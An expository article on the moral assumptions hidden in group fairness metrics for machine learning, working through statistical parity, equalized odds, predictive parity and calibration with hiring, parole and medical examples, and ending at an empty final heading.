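# Normative commitments in group fairness metrics for machine learning

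## What a group fairness metric measures and where values enter

A group fairness metric is a number that compares how a machine-learning model treats different groups of people. To compute one, an analyst calculates a statistic of the model's decisions or errors for each group, such as the share of applicants it accepts, and measures how far apart the results are. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a treatment or bail, and auditors use these metrics to check the models for discrimination. The groups are usually based on characteristics that have long been grounds for unjustified treatment, such as race, sex, religion or disability. Other methods examine whether a model treats similar individuals alike, or whether a person's group caused the decision. Group metrics require only a table of decisions, and sometimes outcomes, without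 a definition of "similar" or a causal theory, which probably explains much of their popularity.

Research on the subject grew quickly after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and concluded that it was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, its developer, defended it with a different metric. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the same court data from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' figures were correct. They disagreed about which figure ought to be equal across groups, and no further calculation could settle that. Chouldechova called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A gap of 18 percentage points between groups is a fact about a model, but calling the gap unfair also requires a claim about what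 each group ought to get, which is the metric's normative commitment.

### Two groups of applicants

Suppose an employer uses a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, to screen 200 job applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. The classifier either selects an applicant for interview or rejects them. The employer also has a recorded label for each applicant, "qualified" or "not qualified", which the classifier is meant to predict. Counting the applicants in each group by decision and label gives four numbers per group, called a confusion matrix.

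| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected (true positives, TP) | 48 | 24 |
| Qualified, rejected (false negatives, FN) | 12 | 6 |
| Not qualified, selected (false positives, FP) | 8 | 14 |
| Not qualified, rejected (true negatives, TN) | 32 | 56 |

The base rate, the share of a group whose label is positive, is 60% in group A and 30% in group B. The selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, is 56% in group A and 38% in group B.

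In this example, a positive decision favours the applicant. Courts and lenders often use "positive" the other way round, for the defendant who reoffends or the borrower who defaults, so a false positive harms the person concerned. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) warn in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, the standard textbook, that this inversion often causes confusion. It helps to check which meaning each fairness report uses before comparing them.

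### The standard metrics

In the formulas below, D = 1 means that the classifier selects the person, Y = 1 means that the person is labeled "qualified", and G is the person's group. P(D = 1 | Y = 1) is the probability that a person is selected given that they are labeled qualified. In a finite table of applicants, it is the share of applicants labeled qualified whom the classifier selects.

Statistical parity, which many papers call demographic parity, compares selection rates:

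P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Demographic parity requires a classifier to select the same share of each group. The employer's classifier selects 56% of one group and 38% of another, a gap of 18 percentage points. Its impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, is 38/56, or 0.68. A US guideline, the four-fifths rule, treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

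An auditor can compute statistical parity without labels because its formula does not include the true outcome, Y. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) attribute the metric's wide use in practice to this. They point to an inquiry into checks on Dutch student grants and to a Netherlands Institute for Human Rights framework for cases where profiling selects people for closer investigation. In such cases, nobody knows the true outcomes for the people the system did not select.

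Because statistical parity leaves out the label, it doesn't measure how well a company selects people within each group. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires carefully from one group and carelessly from another, at the same rate. The company satisfies statistical parity, but the second group ends up with more unsuitable hires and a poor track record that the company itself produced.

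Equal opportunity brings the label in. It compares true positive rates (TPR):

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

The classifier selects 80% of the qualified people in each group (48 of 60 in group A and 24 of 30 in group B). Medical diagnosis shows why someone might care about this rate in particular. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) gives the example of a test that detects a severe disease in 90% of the sick people in one group and 60% of those in another, so it misses the disease in 10% of the first group's patients and 40% of the second's.

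Equalized odds keeps that condition and adds equal false positive rates (FPR):

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The classifier also selects the same share of unqualified people in each group, 20% (8 of 40 and 14 of 70). Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016).

Predictive parity swaps the event and the condition. It starts from the people selected and looks at how many of them turn out to be qualified, a share that goes by the name of precision or positive predictive value (PPV):

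P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Predictive parity requires that the same share of selected people be qualified in every group. The employer's classifier falls well short of this: 48 of the 56 people it selects from group A are qualified (86%), but only 24 of the 38 from group B are (63%). An interviewer who meets everyone selected will see a higher share of unqualified candidates from group B, and may attribute this to the group rather than to the classifier.

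Accuracy equality compares the share of correct decisions of either kind:

P(D = Y | G = A) = P(D = Y | G = B)

Accuracy parity, which *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) lists among the usual group metrics, requires a classifier to be right equally often in each group. For example, a classifier could be 80% accurate in two groups of 100 people, making 20 mistakes in each. In group A, 12 of the 20 mistakes could be rejections of qualified people, while in group B, 14 of the 20 could be acceptances of unqualified people. Accuracy parity counts both kinds of mistake equally, which is a value judgment about how much harm each does.

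Calibration within groups applies to scores, the probabilities that many models produce before anyone draws a line between yes and no. With R for the score:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = B) = r

A score is calibrated if, in each group, the share of people with a given score who are qualified equals that score, so that 70% of those who score 0.7 are qualified. Chouldechova uses a looser version, which requires only that the share at each score be the same in both groups. Barocas and colleagues prove that relabelling the scores turns the looser version into the stricter one, so the difference matters little. The difference between calibration and predictive parity matters more, because a well-calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given cut-off if the two groups' scores are distributed differently above it.

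The employer's classifier outputs only yes or no, but one can treat that as a score with two values. Of the 94 people selected, 72 (77%) are qualified. A manager who reads "selected" as "77% likely to be qualified" will be right on average, but will underestimate that likelihood for group A and overestimate it for group B.

| Metric | Statistic | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
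| Statistical parity | Selection rate | 56% | 38% | No |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Equalized odds | True and false positive rates | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% | Yes |
| Predictive parity | Precision | 86% | 63% | No |
| Accuracy equality | Accuracy | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Calibration within groups | Share qualified among selected and among rejected | 86%, 27% | 63%, 10% | No |

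The employer could publish the rows that end in "yes", and a rejected applicant from group B could reply with the other rows. Both would be citing correct numbers, as both sides did in the COMPAS dispute.

### Why nobody can have all of them

No classifier can satisfy every row when the base rates differ. Even a perfect classifier, which selects exactly the qualified people, would select 60% of group A and 30% of group B and so fail statistical parity. A classifier that selects some unqualified applicants along with qualified ones must, as a matter of arithmetic, violate either equalized odds or predictive parity.

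Write p for a group's base rate. Among the people selected, a share PPV are true positives and the remaining 1 − PPV are false positives, so the ratio FP/TP equals (1 − PPV)/PPV. The error rates yield the same ratio by another route. In a group of n people, pn are qualified and the classifier selects TPR × pn of them; (1 − p)n are not qualified and it selects FPR × (1 − p)n of those. Equating the two expressions for FP/TP and solving for the false positive rate gives

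FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For the two groups of applicants:

Group A: 60/40 × 8/48 × 0.80 = 1.50 × 0.167 × 0.80 = 0.20

Group B: 30/70 × 14/24 × 0.80 = 0.429 × 0.583 × 0.80 = 0.20

The factor p/(1 − p), the odds that a group member is qualified, is a property of the applicants, so redesigning the classifier cannot change it. These odds are 3.5 times as large in group A as in group B, so at least one other term in the equation must differ between the groups to offset that ratio.

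In the employer's classifier, the difference in base rates shows up entirely in precision, and group B has 3.5 times as many false positives per true positive as group A. Suppose the employer requires 86% precision in both groups and still wants to find 24 of the 30 qualified people in group B. It can then accept only 4 false positives there, because 24 out of 28 is 86%. The false positive rate in group B drops to 5.7% while group A's stays at 20%, so equalized odds fails. Or suppose the employer keeps both precision and the false positive rate equal across the groups. The true positive rate in group B must then be 3.5 times that in group A, so group A's can be at most 29%, because no rate exceeds 100%. The employer would have to turn away at least 43 of group A's 60 qualified applicants.

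Statistical parity faces the same obstacle. A group's selection rate equals p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If the two groups share the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR), here 0.3 × 0.6, which is the 18-point gap. Bargh and colleagues note that this product is zero only if the base rates match or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the classifier selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, as a lottery would.

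These results date from 2016 and 2017. Chouldechova published the identity above, with 1 minus the false negative rate in place of the true positive rate, to explain the error rates of COMPAS. In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years, which makes the odds factor about 1.6. COMPAS satisfied predictive parity at the cut-offs that mattered, so its error rates had to differ. Chouldechova concluded that the imbalance was not a coincidence and that the developer could not remove it while keeping predictive parity.

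Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for positives in every group, and the same average score for negatives in every group. A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Meeting them approximately still requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to human judges as well as algorithms because it does not depend on how the scores are produced.

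The severity of this conflict depends on how much difference between groups an organisation will tolerate. Chouldechova found that letting the precision of COMPAS differ between groups by even a few points allows quite a wide range of error rates. An organisation that tolerates small differences may never notice the conflict if its groups have similar base rates, but it will if the base rates are 60% and 30%.

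The theorems leave open which metric to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one, while Chouldechova leans towards letting precision differ, at least for some uses. Suppose a high-risk score brings a harsher sentence. Then, among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in sentence between the groups is the difference in their false positive rates times the gap between the harsher and the milder sentence. Unequal false positive rates therefore mean extra punishment for people in one group who did nothing to deserve it. This is a good argument, but it depends on what the score is for. Where a high score brings help instead of punishment, as with some tools for planning supervision after conviction, a false positive does not have this effect. The case for statistical parity also depends on the use. Chouldechova considers it well suited to hiring and admissions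 but hard to justify for predicting reoffending, although the formula is the same in both settings.

Writers who report only one fairness metric have made a choice, whether or not they noticed. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) objects to such studies because a single figure can hide the trade-off that practitioners most need to see.

### Measure, criterion, constraint

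People use "fairness metric" to mean a measure, a criterion or a constraint, which involve different degrees of normative commitment. A measure gives the size of a gap, such as an 18-point difference in selection rates. A criterion sets a standard for the gap, such as that it should be zero. A constraint requires the developer to use only a classifier that meets that standard.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, treat a criterion as a condition that either holds or fails, and a metric as a measure of how far a system is from meeting it. Adding a threshold, such as "less than 5 points", gives an approximate criterion. They note that one criterion allows several metrics, such as a difference or a ratio, and that each highlights something slightly different. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, lay out the same steps for a formula: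 a statistic for each group, a score such as the absolute difference between the groups, and a required value for that score, usually zero.

In everyday use, people treat measuring a gap and judging whether it is acceptable as one step. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) defines statistical parity as a gap that must not exceed a small tolerance, so the definition includes both the measure and the criterion. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes standard practice as picking a metric, computing one number on a test set and comparing it with a fixed threshold. Nothing in that routine prompts anyone to ask why the threshold, or zero, is the right target.

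A person can reasonably accept a group fairness metric as a measure without accepting it as a constraint. A regulator may want every employer to publish selection rates by group, and treat a large gap as a reason to investigate, without believing that justice requires equal rates. Measuring still requires judgement about which groups to compare, but it commits the user to far less than imposing the metric as a constraint does.

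A constraint also has consequences that the gap alone does not show. If the employer must raise group B's selection rate to 56%, it has to select 56 people from a group with only 30 qualified members. At least 26 of those selected will be unqualified, so the false positive rate in group B rises from 20% to at least 37%. Wilms and Heitz review proofs that a decision-maker pursuing its own benefit under statistical parity or equal true positive rates does best with a separate cut-off for each group. Under predictive parity, which requires equal precision, the best rule may set an upper limit on the chance of success for one group. It would then accept people with a lower chance of success and reject those with a higher one, which few people who endorse predictive parity as a measure have in mind.

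A developer can also treat the gap as a quantity to reduce alongside error, with no fixed limit. *Cherry on the Cake* (2024) distinguishes such a measure to minimise from a constraint to satisfy. Barocas and colleagues are wary of optimising for these criteria at all, because a system can satisfy any one of them and still be blatantly unfair. They would rather use the figures to reveal problems. That seems right for a first look at a system, but an organisation that finds an unacceptable gap will still have to decide what would count as closing it.

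### Explicit and implicit targets

Whether group B's selection rate of 38% is too low depends on the comparison. It is too low compared with group A's rate of 56%, but it is higher than group B's own base rate of 30%. On the second comparison, group A has grounds for complaint, because the classifier selects eight more people from group B than the group has qualified members and four fewer from group A.

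In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) distinguish references, comparators and targets. A reference records what a population looks like. A comparator is whatever a result is compared with. A target is a comparator that somebody has adopted as what the result ought to be. They asked six language models to invent a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each, and between 77% and 100% of each model's characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, and an equal split between two categories would give 50%. Each figure is a possible comparator, and the outputs do not determine which one should be the target. Someone who picks the 33.0% has made matching the present labour market the goal, perhaps without meaning to.

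A target is explicit when its users state what the result ought to be and give a reason. "Qualified applicants should have the same chance of an interview whatever their group, because being qualified entitles them to an interview" is an explicit target, and a reader can dispute it. A target is implicit when it is part of the formula but nobody has stated it. Calling a gap unfairness makes a gap of zero the target. The employer who reports "a fairness gap of 18 points" has adopted equal selection rates as the right result and set aside the difference in recorded qualifications, even if nobody states this in the report.

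Implicit targets appear to be common. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of audits of image generators, found that the audits mostly do not defend precise ideals such as a uniform gender split. Zheng and colleagues observe that audits of generated content typically take their targets as given. An implicit target may still be a good one, but leaving it unstated keeps others from checking.

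Anyone who chooses a metric, or reads a report that relies on one, therefore has to first work out the target from the formula. They then have to examine the assumptions about labels and causes, and how the comparison rule turns group figures into a verdict. Only then can they judge a metric that has no stated purpose, or one that is justified by appeal to discrimination law. The last task is to write the target down and settle who is entitled to set it.

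## Finding the target in a metric's formula

A reader can work out most of a metric's target from its formula by asking four questions. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, proposed them as part of a general framework for group fairness. They treat a decision system as a way of spreading benefits and harms over people, so they can draw on theories of distributive justice, the part of political philosophy that deals with who ought to get what. The questions are:

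1. What counts as the benefit? Call it V, the good or harm that a person gets from the decision.
2. What gives people an equal claim to that benefit? This is the claim condition, J. Being qualified is one example.
3. Which groups does the metric compare?
4. Which pattern of justice must the benefit follow across those groups? Equality is one pattern, and a guaranteed minimum for everyone is another.

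The answers fit into one general form, where E[V | ...] is the average benefit among the people described after the bar:

E[V | J = j, G = A] = E[V | J = j, G = B]

Among people with the same claim, both groups should get the same benefit on average. Equal opportunity, for example, requires P(D = 1 | Y = 1) to be the same in each group. The event before the bar, being selected, is the benefit. The condition after the bar, apart from group membership, is the claim condition, which here is being qualified. The equals sign is the pattern of justice. All the standard metrics require equality, so anyone who uses one has accepted equality as the pattern.

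### What the benefit leaves out

A binary decision has four possible results for a person, and each may be worth something different. Write w with two subscripts for that worth, the decision first and the label second, so that w₁₀ is the value of being selected while unqualified. Then

V = w₁₁ × D × Y + w₁₀ × D × (1 − Y) + w₀₁ × (1 − D) × Y + w₀₀ × (1 − D) × (1 − Y)

For any one person, three of the four products are zero, and the fourth equals the value of what happened to that person.

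Statistical parity results from assigning a value w₁ to selection and a value w₀ to rejection, regardless of whether the person is qualified. The average benefit in a group is then w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) × selection rate. If the values do not depend on the group and w₁ ≠ w₀, the average benefits match exactly when the selection rates match. Either value can be the larger one, so the result also holds when selection is a burden, as on a list of people to investigate for fraud. A reader therefore has to look at how the metric is used, not just at its formula, to tell whether it equalizes something people want.

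The gap in average benefit depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. Suppose an interview is worth 1 to a qualified applicant and −0.5 to an unqualified one, who gives up a day and then fails. Rejection is worth 0. The average benefit is (48 − 8 × 0.5)/100, or 0.44, in group A and (24 − 14 × 0.5)/100, or 0.17, in group B. The gap is 0.27, compared with 0.18 when every interview is worth 1. An employer who reports the 18-point gap in selection rates has assumed that an interview benefits the 14 unqualified people selected from group B as much as the 24 qualified ones.

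The same questions work for metrics that the framework doesn't list. For accuracy equality, V is 1 for a qualified applicant who gets an interview and for an unqualified applicant who does not, and everyone has an equal claim. The target is for the classifier to be correct equally often for both groups. This assumes that a correct rejection does as much good to the person rejected as an interview does to a qualified applicant, which few rejected applicants would accept.

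### Choosing claims and groups

The claim condition matters even when everyone agrees that shares should be equal. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) gives the example of Australia's child care subsidy. Dividing its budget equally among families would give each family about 1,275 Australian dollars a month, while dividing it equally among children would give about 896 for each child. Dividing by child would give more to families with several children and less to families with one.

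Conditional statistical parity brings in a claim condition that the employer chooses. It compares selection rates among people who share some attribute L that the employer considers a legitimate reason to treat applicants differently:

P(D = 1 | L = l, G = A) = P(D = 1 | L = l, G = B)

Suppose L is a professional licence held by 80 people in group A and 40 in group B. In each group, the classifier selects 65% of licence holders and 20% of everyone else. That makes 52 + 4 = 56 people from group A and 26 + 12 = 38 from group B, the same totals as before. Conditional statistical parity holds, and the whole 18-point gap comes from the difference in how many people hold a licence. Anyone who calls this result fair has accepted that the employer need not make up for that difference.

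The choice of L needs its own justification. In *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*, Hertweck and Heitz (2021) describe a bank whose clerks let men pay late more often than women, so a woman is a better credit risk than a man with the same recorded history. Equal approval rates among people with the same history would therefore put women at a disadvantage.

Choosing the groups is also a normative commitment. Hertweck and Heitz note that comparing women with men cannot reveal unfair treatment of non-binary people, and that separate comparisons by gender and by race can miss harm to black women. Baumann and colleagues also want group membership to be a plausible direct or indirect cause of inequality. Otherwise, an analyst who tried enough groupings would find a gap that gives nobody grounds for complaint, such as one between people born on odd and even dates.

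### The targets as ordinary sentences

The four answers are enough to write each metric's target as a sentence about the employer. In every row, the groups are A and B and the pattern is equality.

| Metric | Benefit V | Claim condition J | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Selection | None; everyone has an equal claim | Applicants from both groups should have the same chance of an interview, qualified or not. |
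| Conditional statistical parity | Selection | Same value of a chosen attribute, such as a licence | Applicants with the same licence status should have the same chance of an interview in both groups, however many in each group hold a licence. |
| Equal opportunity | Selection | Being qualified | Qualified applicants should have the same chance of an interview in both groups, however unqualified applicants fare. |
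| False positive rate parity | Selection | Being unqualified | Unqualified applicants should have the same chance of an interview in both groups, however qualified applicants fare. |
| Predictive parity | Being qualified | Having been selected | The people interviewed should be equally likely to be qualified in both groups, however many qualified people the employer rejects. |

Equalized odds combines the targets of equal opportunity and false positive rate parity. It still allows an interview to be worth more to qualified people than to unqualified people, because it compares groups separately among the qualified and among the unqualified, without adding the two together.

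Even a popular metric is open to dispute once it is written out like this. Baumann and colleagues consider a bank that adopts equal opportunity for men and women. The bank assumes that a loan is worth the same to every borrower who would repay, and that only those borrowers have a claim, so what happens to people who default does not count. It also accepts equal approval rates even when they leave both men and women worse off. In the hiring example, a classifier that selected 40% of the qualified people in each group would satisfy equal opportunity just as well as the present one, which selects 80%.

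Excluding defaulters is probably the hardest of these to defend. In a lending example, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) scores a repaid loan at +10 for the borrower and a default at −5, since the borrower ends up in debt. Refusal scores −1 for someone who would have repaid and 0 for someone who would not. Equal opportunity uses only the +10 and the −1, so a bank could lend recklessly to one group and push many of its members into debt without changing the metric.

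### Where the reading is strained

Some of the sentences in the table sound odd, but the same formula can give a more plausible target in another setting. It is hard to see why unqualified applicants would have a claim to interviews, let alone an equal one. In a criminal court, where the positive decision is a high-risk rating, the target becomes "people who would not reoffend should face the same risk of detention whatever their group", which many people would readily accept.

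Predictive parity is harder to defend. The benefit in its row is being qualified, but the employer does not hand out qualifications. Taken literally, the metric implies that being selected entitles people to be qualified, which reverses the usual order. One could instead argue that an interview takes applicants' time, so those who attend should have the same prospect of it being worthwhile. This aim is reasonable but modest, and it concerns only the people the employer selected.

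This causes a practical problem because the employer decides who meets the claim condition. Precision in group A is 48 out of 56, or six in seven. The employer could satisfy predictive parity exactly by interviewing seven people from group B, six of them qualified, and turning away the group's other 24 qualified applicants.

Hertweck and Heitz look for a better justification of predictive parity and consider the outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed for detecting discrimination in lending. If a bank lends to men whose chance of repaying is above 30%, but only to women whose chance is above 70%, the women who get loans will repay more often. Unequal repayment rates might therefore indicate unequal cut-offs, but they also depend on how far above the cut-off people are. Suppose a bank lends to everyone with a chance above 50%. If the women above that line mostly have a 90% chance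 and the men a 60% chance, their repayment rates will differ even though the cut-off is the same. Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. Hertweck and Heitz therefore conclude that the outcome test does not explain why predictive parity should matter morally.

They find a more promising case in recommendations and warnings. A car rental company, for example, might warn some customers that a particular Ferrari is too dangerous for them. Customers who get the warning can rightly expect a higher chance of injury than those who do not. The warning should mean the same thing for every group, or members of one group will take it too seriously and members of another not seriously enough. Here the "benefit" is an outcome that the person can still influence, and the decision is information about it. So predictive parity is better suited to systems that inform people than to systems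 that select them.

### A cancer drug and the wrong benefit

Baumann's dissertation contains a medical case in which the implicit benefit causes harm. A hospital has a new drug for people with a cancer that will kill them within a year. The drug greatly improves that last year unless it causes side effects, which require another treatment and leave the patient worse off than without the drug. A model estimates each patient's probability p of avoiding the side effects. Both treatments are expensive, so the hospital gives the drug only to patients with p above 50%. Clinical trials did not represent a minority group properly, and its members are much more likely to suffer side effects, so fewer of them get the drug.

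Someone choosing among the standard metrics might well pick statistical parity. All the patients seem equally deserving, so the groups should have equal treatment rates. The four questions lead somewhere else. The groups to compare are the minority and the majority, and there is no claim condition, just as in statistical parity. But the drug does not benefit everyone who takes it. Baumann measures the benefit in disability-adjusted life years, where −1 is the loss of a year of full health:

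| | Would have side effects | Would not have side effects |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Drug | −0.8 | 0 |

Baumann chooses maximin as the pattern of justice, arguing that caution is reasonable in medicine. Maximin favours the rule that gives the worse-off group the highest average benefit.

A patient can expect −0.8 × (1 − p) with the drug and −0.4 without it, so the drug is worth taking only if p is at least 50%. To equalize treatment rates, the hospital has to treat minority patients below 50%, withhold the drug from majority patients above 50%, or do both. Treating a minority patient with p = 40% lowers their expected outcome from −0.4 to −0.48, and withholding the drug from a majority patient with p = 70% lowers theirs from −0.24 to −0.4. Both groups can end up worse off while the gap in treatment rates closes. Maximin avoids this, and with these figures the hospital's original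 rule already satisfies it, because every patient who can expect to gain from the drug gets it.

The conclusion depends on figures that Baumann made up for illustration. The hospital's cut-off, set by cost, happens to fall exactly where patients stop benefiting. If side effects took away 0.5 life years instead of 0.8, the drug would be worth taking for anyone with p above 20%. Treating more minority patients with p between 20% and 50% would then help them, and statistical parity might lead the hospital to do so. Which case holds is a medical question that can't be settled from treatment rates alone.

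### Starting from principles instead

Other writers begin with a moral principle and look for the metric that expresses it. Heidari, Loi, Gummadi and Krause (2019) start from equality of opportunity in the philosophical sense, which is broader than the metric of that name. On this view, it is fair for people to end up with more than others because of their efforts but not because of their circumstances. Baumann and colleagues summarise the approach as taking the difference between the benefit a person gets and the benefit that person's effort would justify, and comparing this difference across groups.

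In the hiring example, the right metric depends on whether being qualified counts as effort or circumstance, even though the data are the same either way. If being qualified reflects effort, qualified applicants in both groups deserve equal chances, which they have at 80%, and equal opportunity is the right metric. If it reflects which schools people could attend, it is a circumstance and cannot justify any difference. The whole 18-point gap is then undeserved, and statistical parity is the right metric.

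In *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, Leben (2020) sets out five grounds for choosing a metric and applies them to a hypothetical parole model in which a positive decision means "high risk".

| | White prisoners | Black prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 600 | 200 |
| Base rate (reoffend) | 48% | 70% |
| Rated high risk | 50% | 50% |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 17% |
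| True positive rate | 93% | 64% |

If designers are responsible mainly for what they intend, they should look at the classifications they intend to produce. Leben links intentions to statistical parity and predictive parity, both of which this model satisfies. On this view, unequal error rates are side effects that the designers foresaw but did not intend. Leben reads Northpointe's defence of COMPAS this way.

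Compensation focuses on the people a decision makes worse off. The metric should be equal false positive rates for a punishment, as in Chouldechova's argument about harsher sentences, and equal false negative rates for assistance, since false negatives deny help to people who should have it. The parole model fails because its false positive rate is 10% for one group and 17% for the other. Leben objects that this approach tolerates any amount of inequality in errors that benefit people. A model could have equal false positive rates and still mistakenly free a far larger share of the dangerous prisoners in one group than in the other.

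The principle that people should get what they deserve leads to conditional statistical parity, with effort as the legitimate attribute, or to equal opportunity if being well qualified is enough to deserve the outcome. The standard objection is that nobody can separate effort from luck, because upbringing and genes also affect how hard people work.

Under Consent, the libertarian principle, each group's base rate counts as what the group brought to the process, so a classifier may reproduce the existing difference between groups but must not enlarge it. The base rates here are 22 percentage points apart. The 7-point difference in false positive rates is therefore acceptable, but the 29-point difference in false negative rates (7% and 36%) is too large. The false positive rates also fail under Leben's formal version, which compares ratios instead of percentage-point differences, because the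 rate for black prisoners is 1.7 times the rate for white prisoners, while the base rate is only 1.4 times as high.

The last ground, consequences, requires no parity. Leben assigns 400 units of harm to the public for releasing a dangerous prisoner, 100 to any detained prisoner, and another 100 if that prisoner would not have reoffended. The best model is the one with the lowest total harm. Fairness enters through weights, for instance by counting the wrongful detention of a black prisoner as 1.4 times as bad because it continues a history of deprivation. Leben's total includes the public, while V in the framework of Baumann and colleagues covers only the people subject to the decision.

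*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) describes an employer that adjusts its model to select more women. A rejected man complains that women with very similar qualifications got interviews. Group fairness seems to have violated individual fairness, the requirement that similar people get similar decisions. Binns argues that the two conflict only when the people using them leave their assumptions unstated.

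His main example is college admissions. Suppose a college believes that unjust conditions cost applicants from one group an average of 100 points on an entrance test. It can then treat a score of 1500 from that group as similar to 1600 from the other. This is individual fairness with an adjusted measure of similarity, and it supports much the same admissions as statistical parity. If the college instead believes that the difference in scores comes from personal choices, unadjusted scores are the right measure of similarity. The matching group metric is then equal calibration, which allows different admission rates if the groups' real outcomes differ. The man who complains is disputing the employer's view of why the groups differ.

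Binns is persuasive about the principles, but some conflict will remain in practice. An adjusted test score and statistical parity agree only if the adjustment accounts for the entire gap between the groups. If adding 100 points closes only half the gap, the college has to choose between them again, even though its assumptions are now explicit. A uniform 100 points also gives the same allowance to the most and least disadvantaged members of a group. Binns accepts that no model can assess each person entirely on their own case, since any model treats people with the same recorded features alike.

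### One formula, several reasons

These accounts often endorse the same metric for different reasons.

| Metric | Leben | Binns | Hertweck and Heitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Designers answer for the results they intend. | Unjust structures caused the difference between groups. | Injustice caused the difference, and correcting it does not harm the disadvantaged group. |
| False positive rate parity | People whom a punishment harms deserve protection from mistakes. | Unjust structures caused the difference between groups. | The label is a good reason for different treatment, and it is unbiased. |
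| Predictive parity or calibration | Designers answer for the results they intend. | The difference has a harmless cause, such as personal choice. | The decision justifies different expectations, as a warning does. |

The sharpest disagreement is in the row for false positive rates. Binns connects the metric with the belief that injustice has shaped the data. Hertweck and Heitz consider it appropriate only if the label is free of bias between the groups. Both can be right if injustice has distorted the model's features, such as test scores, but not the label. If it has also distorted the label, the metric compares error rates among the wrong people.

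Equal opportunity has two justifications in Leben's scheme, desert and compensation. Compensation requires equal false negative rates for assistance, and since a false negative rate is 1 minus the true positive rate, this is the same as requiring equal opportunity. Someone who cares about desert would drop the metric on learning that being "qualified" is mostly a matter of good luck, but someone who cares about compensation might keep it, since people who need help lose out from a mistaken refusal however they came to need it.

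The four questions identify what a metric equalizes and among whom, but the formula doesn't show why anyone should want that. The reason matters because it determines what evidence should change the policy. Suppose the employer adopts equal selection rates because group B had worse schools. It should reconsider once the schools improve, or if the extra interviews turn out to harm group B. If it adopted them because designers are responsible for the results they intend, neither discovery is relevant. An outsider can't tell which reason the employer had from a report that states only the metric.

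### How often researchers give a reason

Published research usually gives no reason for its choice of fairness metric. For *How is fairness measured in practice?*, Putman, Lewis and Rudoler searched three databases for peer-reviewed work from 2015 to March 2025 that tested the fairness of a predictive algorithm on real data. They analysed 312 articles, which used 144 mathematically distinct metrics, and recorded how each article supported its choice.

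| Support for the metric | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cited earlier use only | 235 | 75.3% |
| Plausible argument without evidence | 32 | 10.3% |
| Evidence that the metric suits the context | 15 | 4.8% |
| Replication of an earlier study | 11 | 3.5% |

The remaining 19 articles probably gave no explanation, a category that the survey defines but does not report a count for. Only 47 articles, or 15%, offered a reason of their own, even including arguments that lacked evidence. Earlier use of a metric is a poor substitute for such a reason. Equal false positive rates may have been sensible in a study of bail, but citing that study does not make them sensible for hiring.

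The articles justified their overall approach to fairness somewhat better than their choice of metric. Putman and colleagues judged that 118 of them (38%) fully justified the approach, including 43 that named an ethical, philosophical or theoretical framework and 14 that cited a law or policy. They also found that 254 articles (81%) equated fairness with the absence of a difference between groups or individuals. In the framework's terms, those articles adopted equality as the pattern of justice, mostly without discussing it.

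The survey covers academic articles, so it provides little evidence about audits inside companies, and its categories required some judgement. These limitations are unlikely to account for a figure as high as 75%. Two of the 312 articles reported consulting people who apply the algorithm, and none reported consulting the people it is applied to.

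## Checking what the target assumes about labels and causes

"Qualified applicants should have the same chance of an interview in both groups" is a moral claim about qualified people, but the employer's data only show whom somebody recorded as qualified. An employer who cites equal true positive rates as evidence of fairness therefore assumes that the label identifies qualified people, and does so equally well in both groups. If that assumption is false, the employer can hold the right moral view, compute the metric correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about fairness.

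One way to list these assumptions is to rewrite the target in terms of what the data record. If the labels came from recruiters, "qualified applicants" becomes "applicants whom a recruiter marked as qualified after reading their CV". Every difference between the two phrases is an assumption. Statistical parity does not use the label, so its assumptions mostly concern causes. Someone who objects to the 18-point gap in selection rates, despite a 30-point gap in recorded qualifications, must believe either that the recorded gap is not real or that it should not count against group B.

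### Two worldviews

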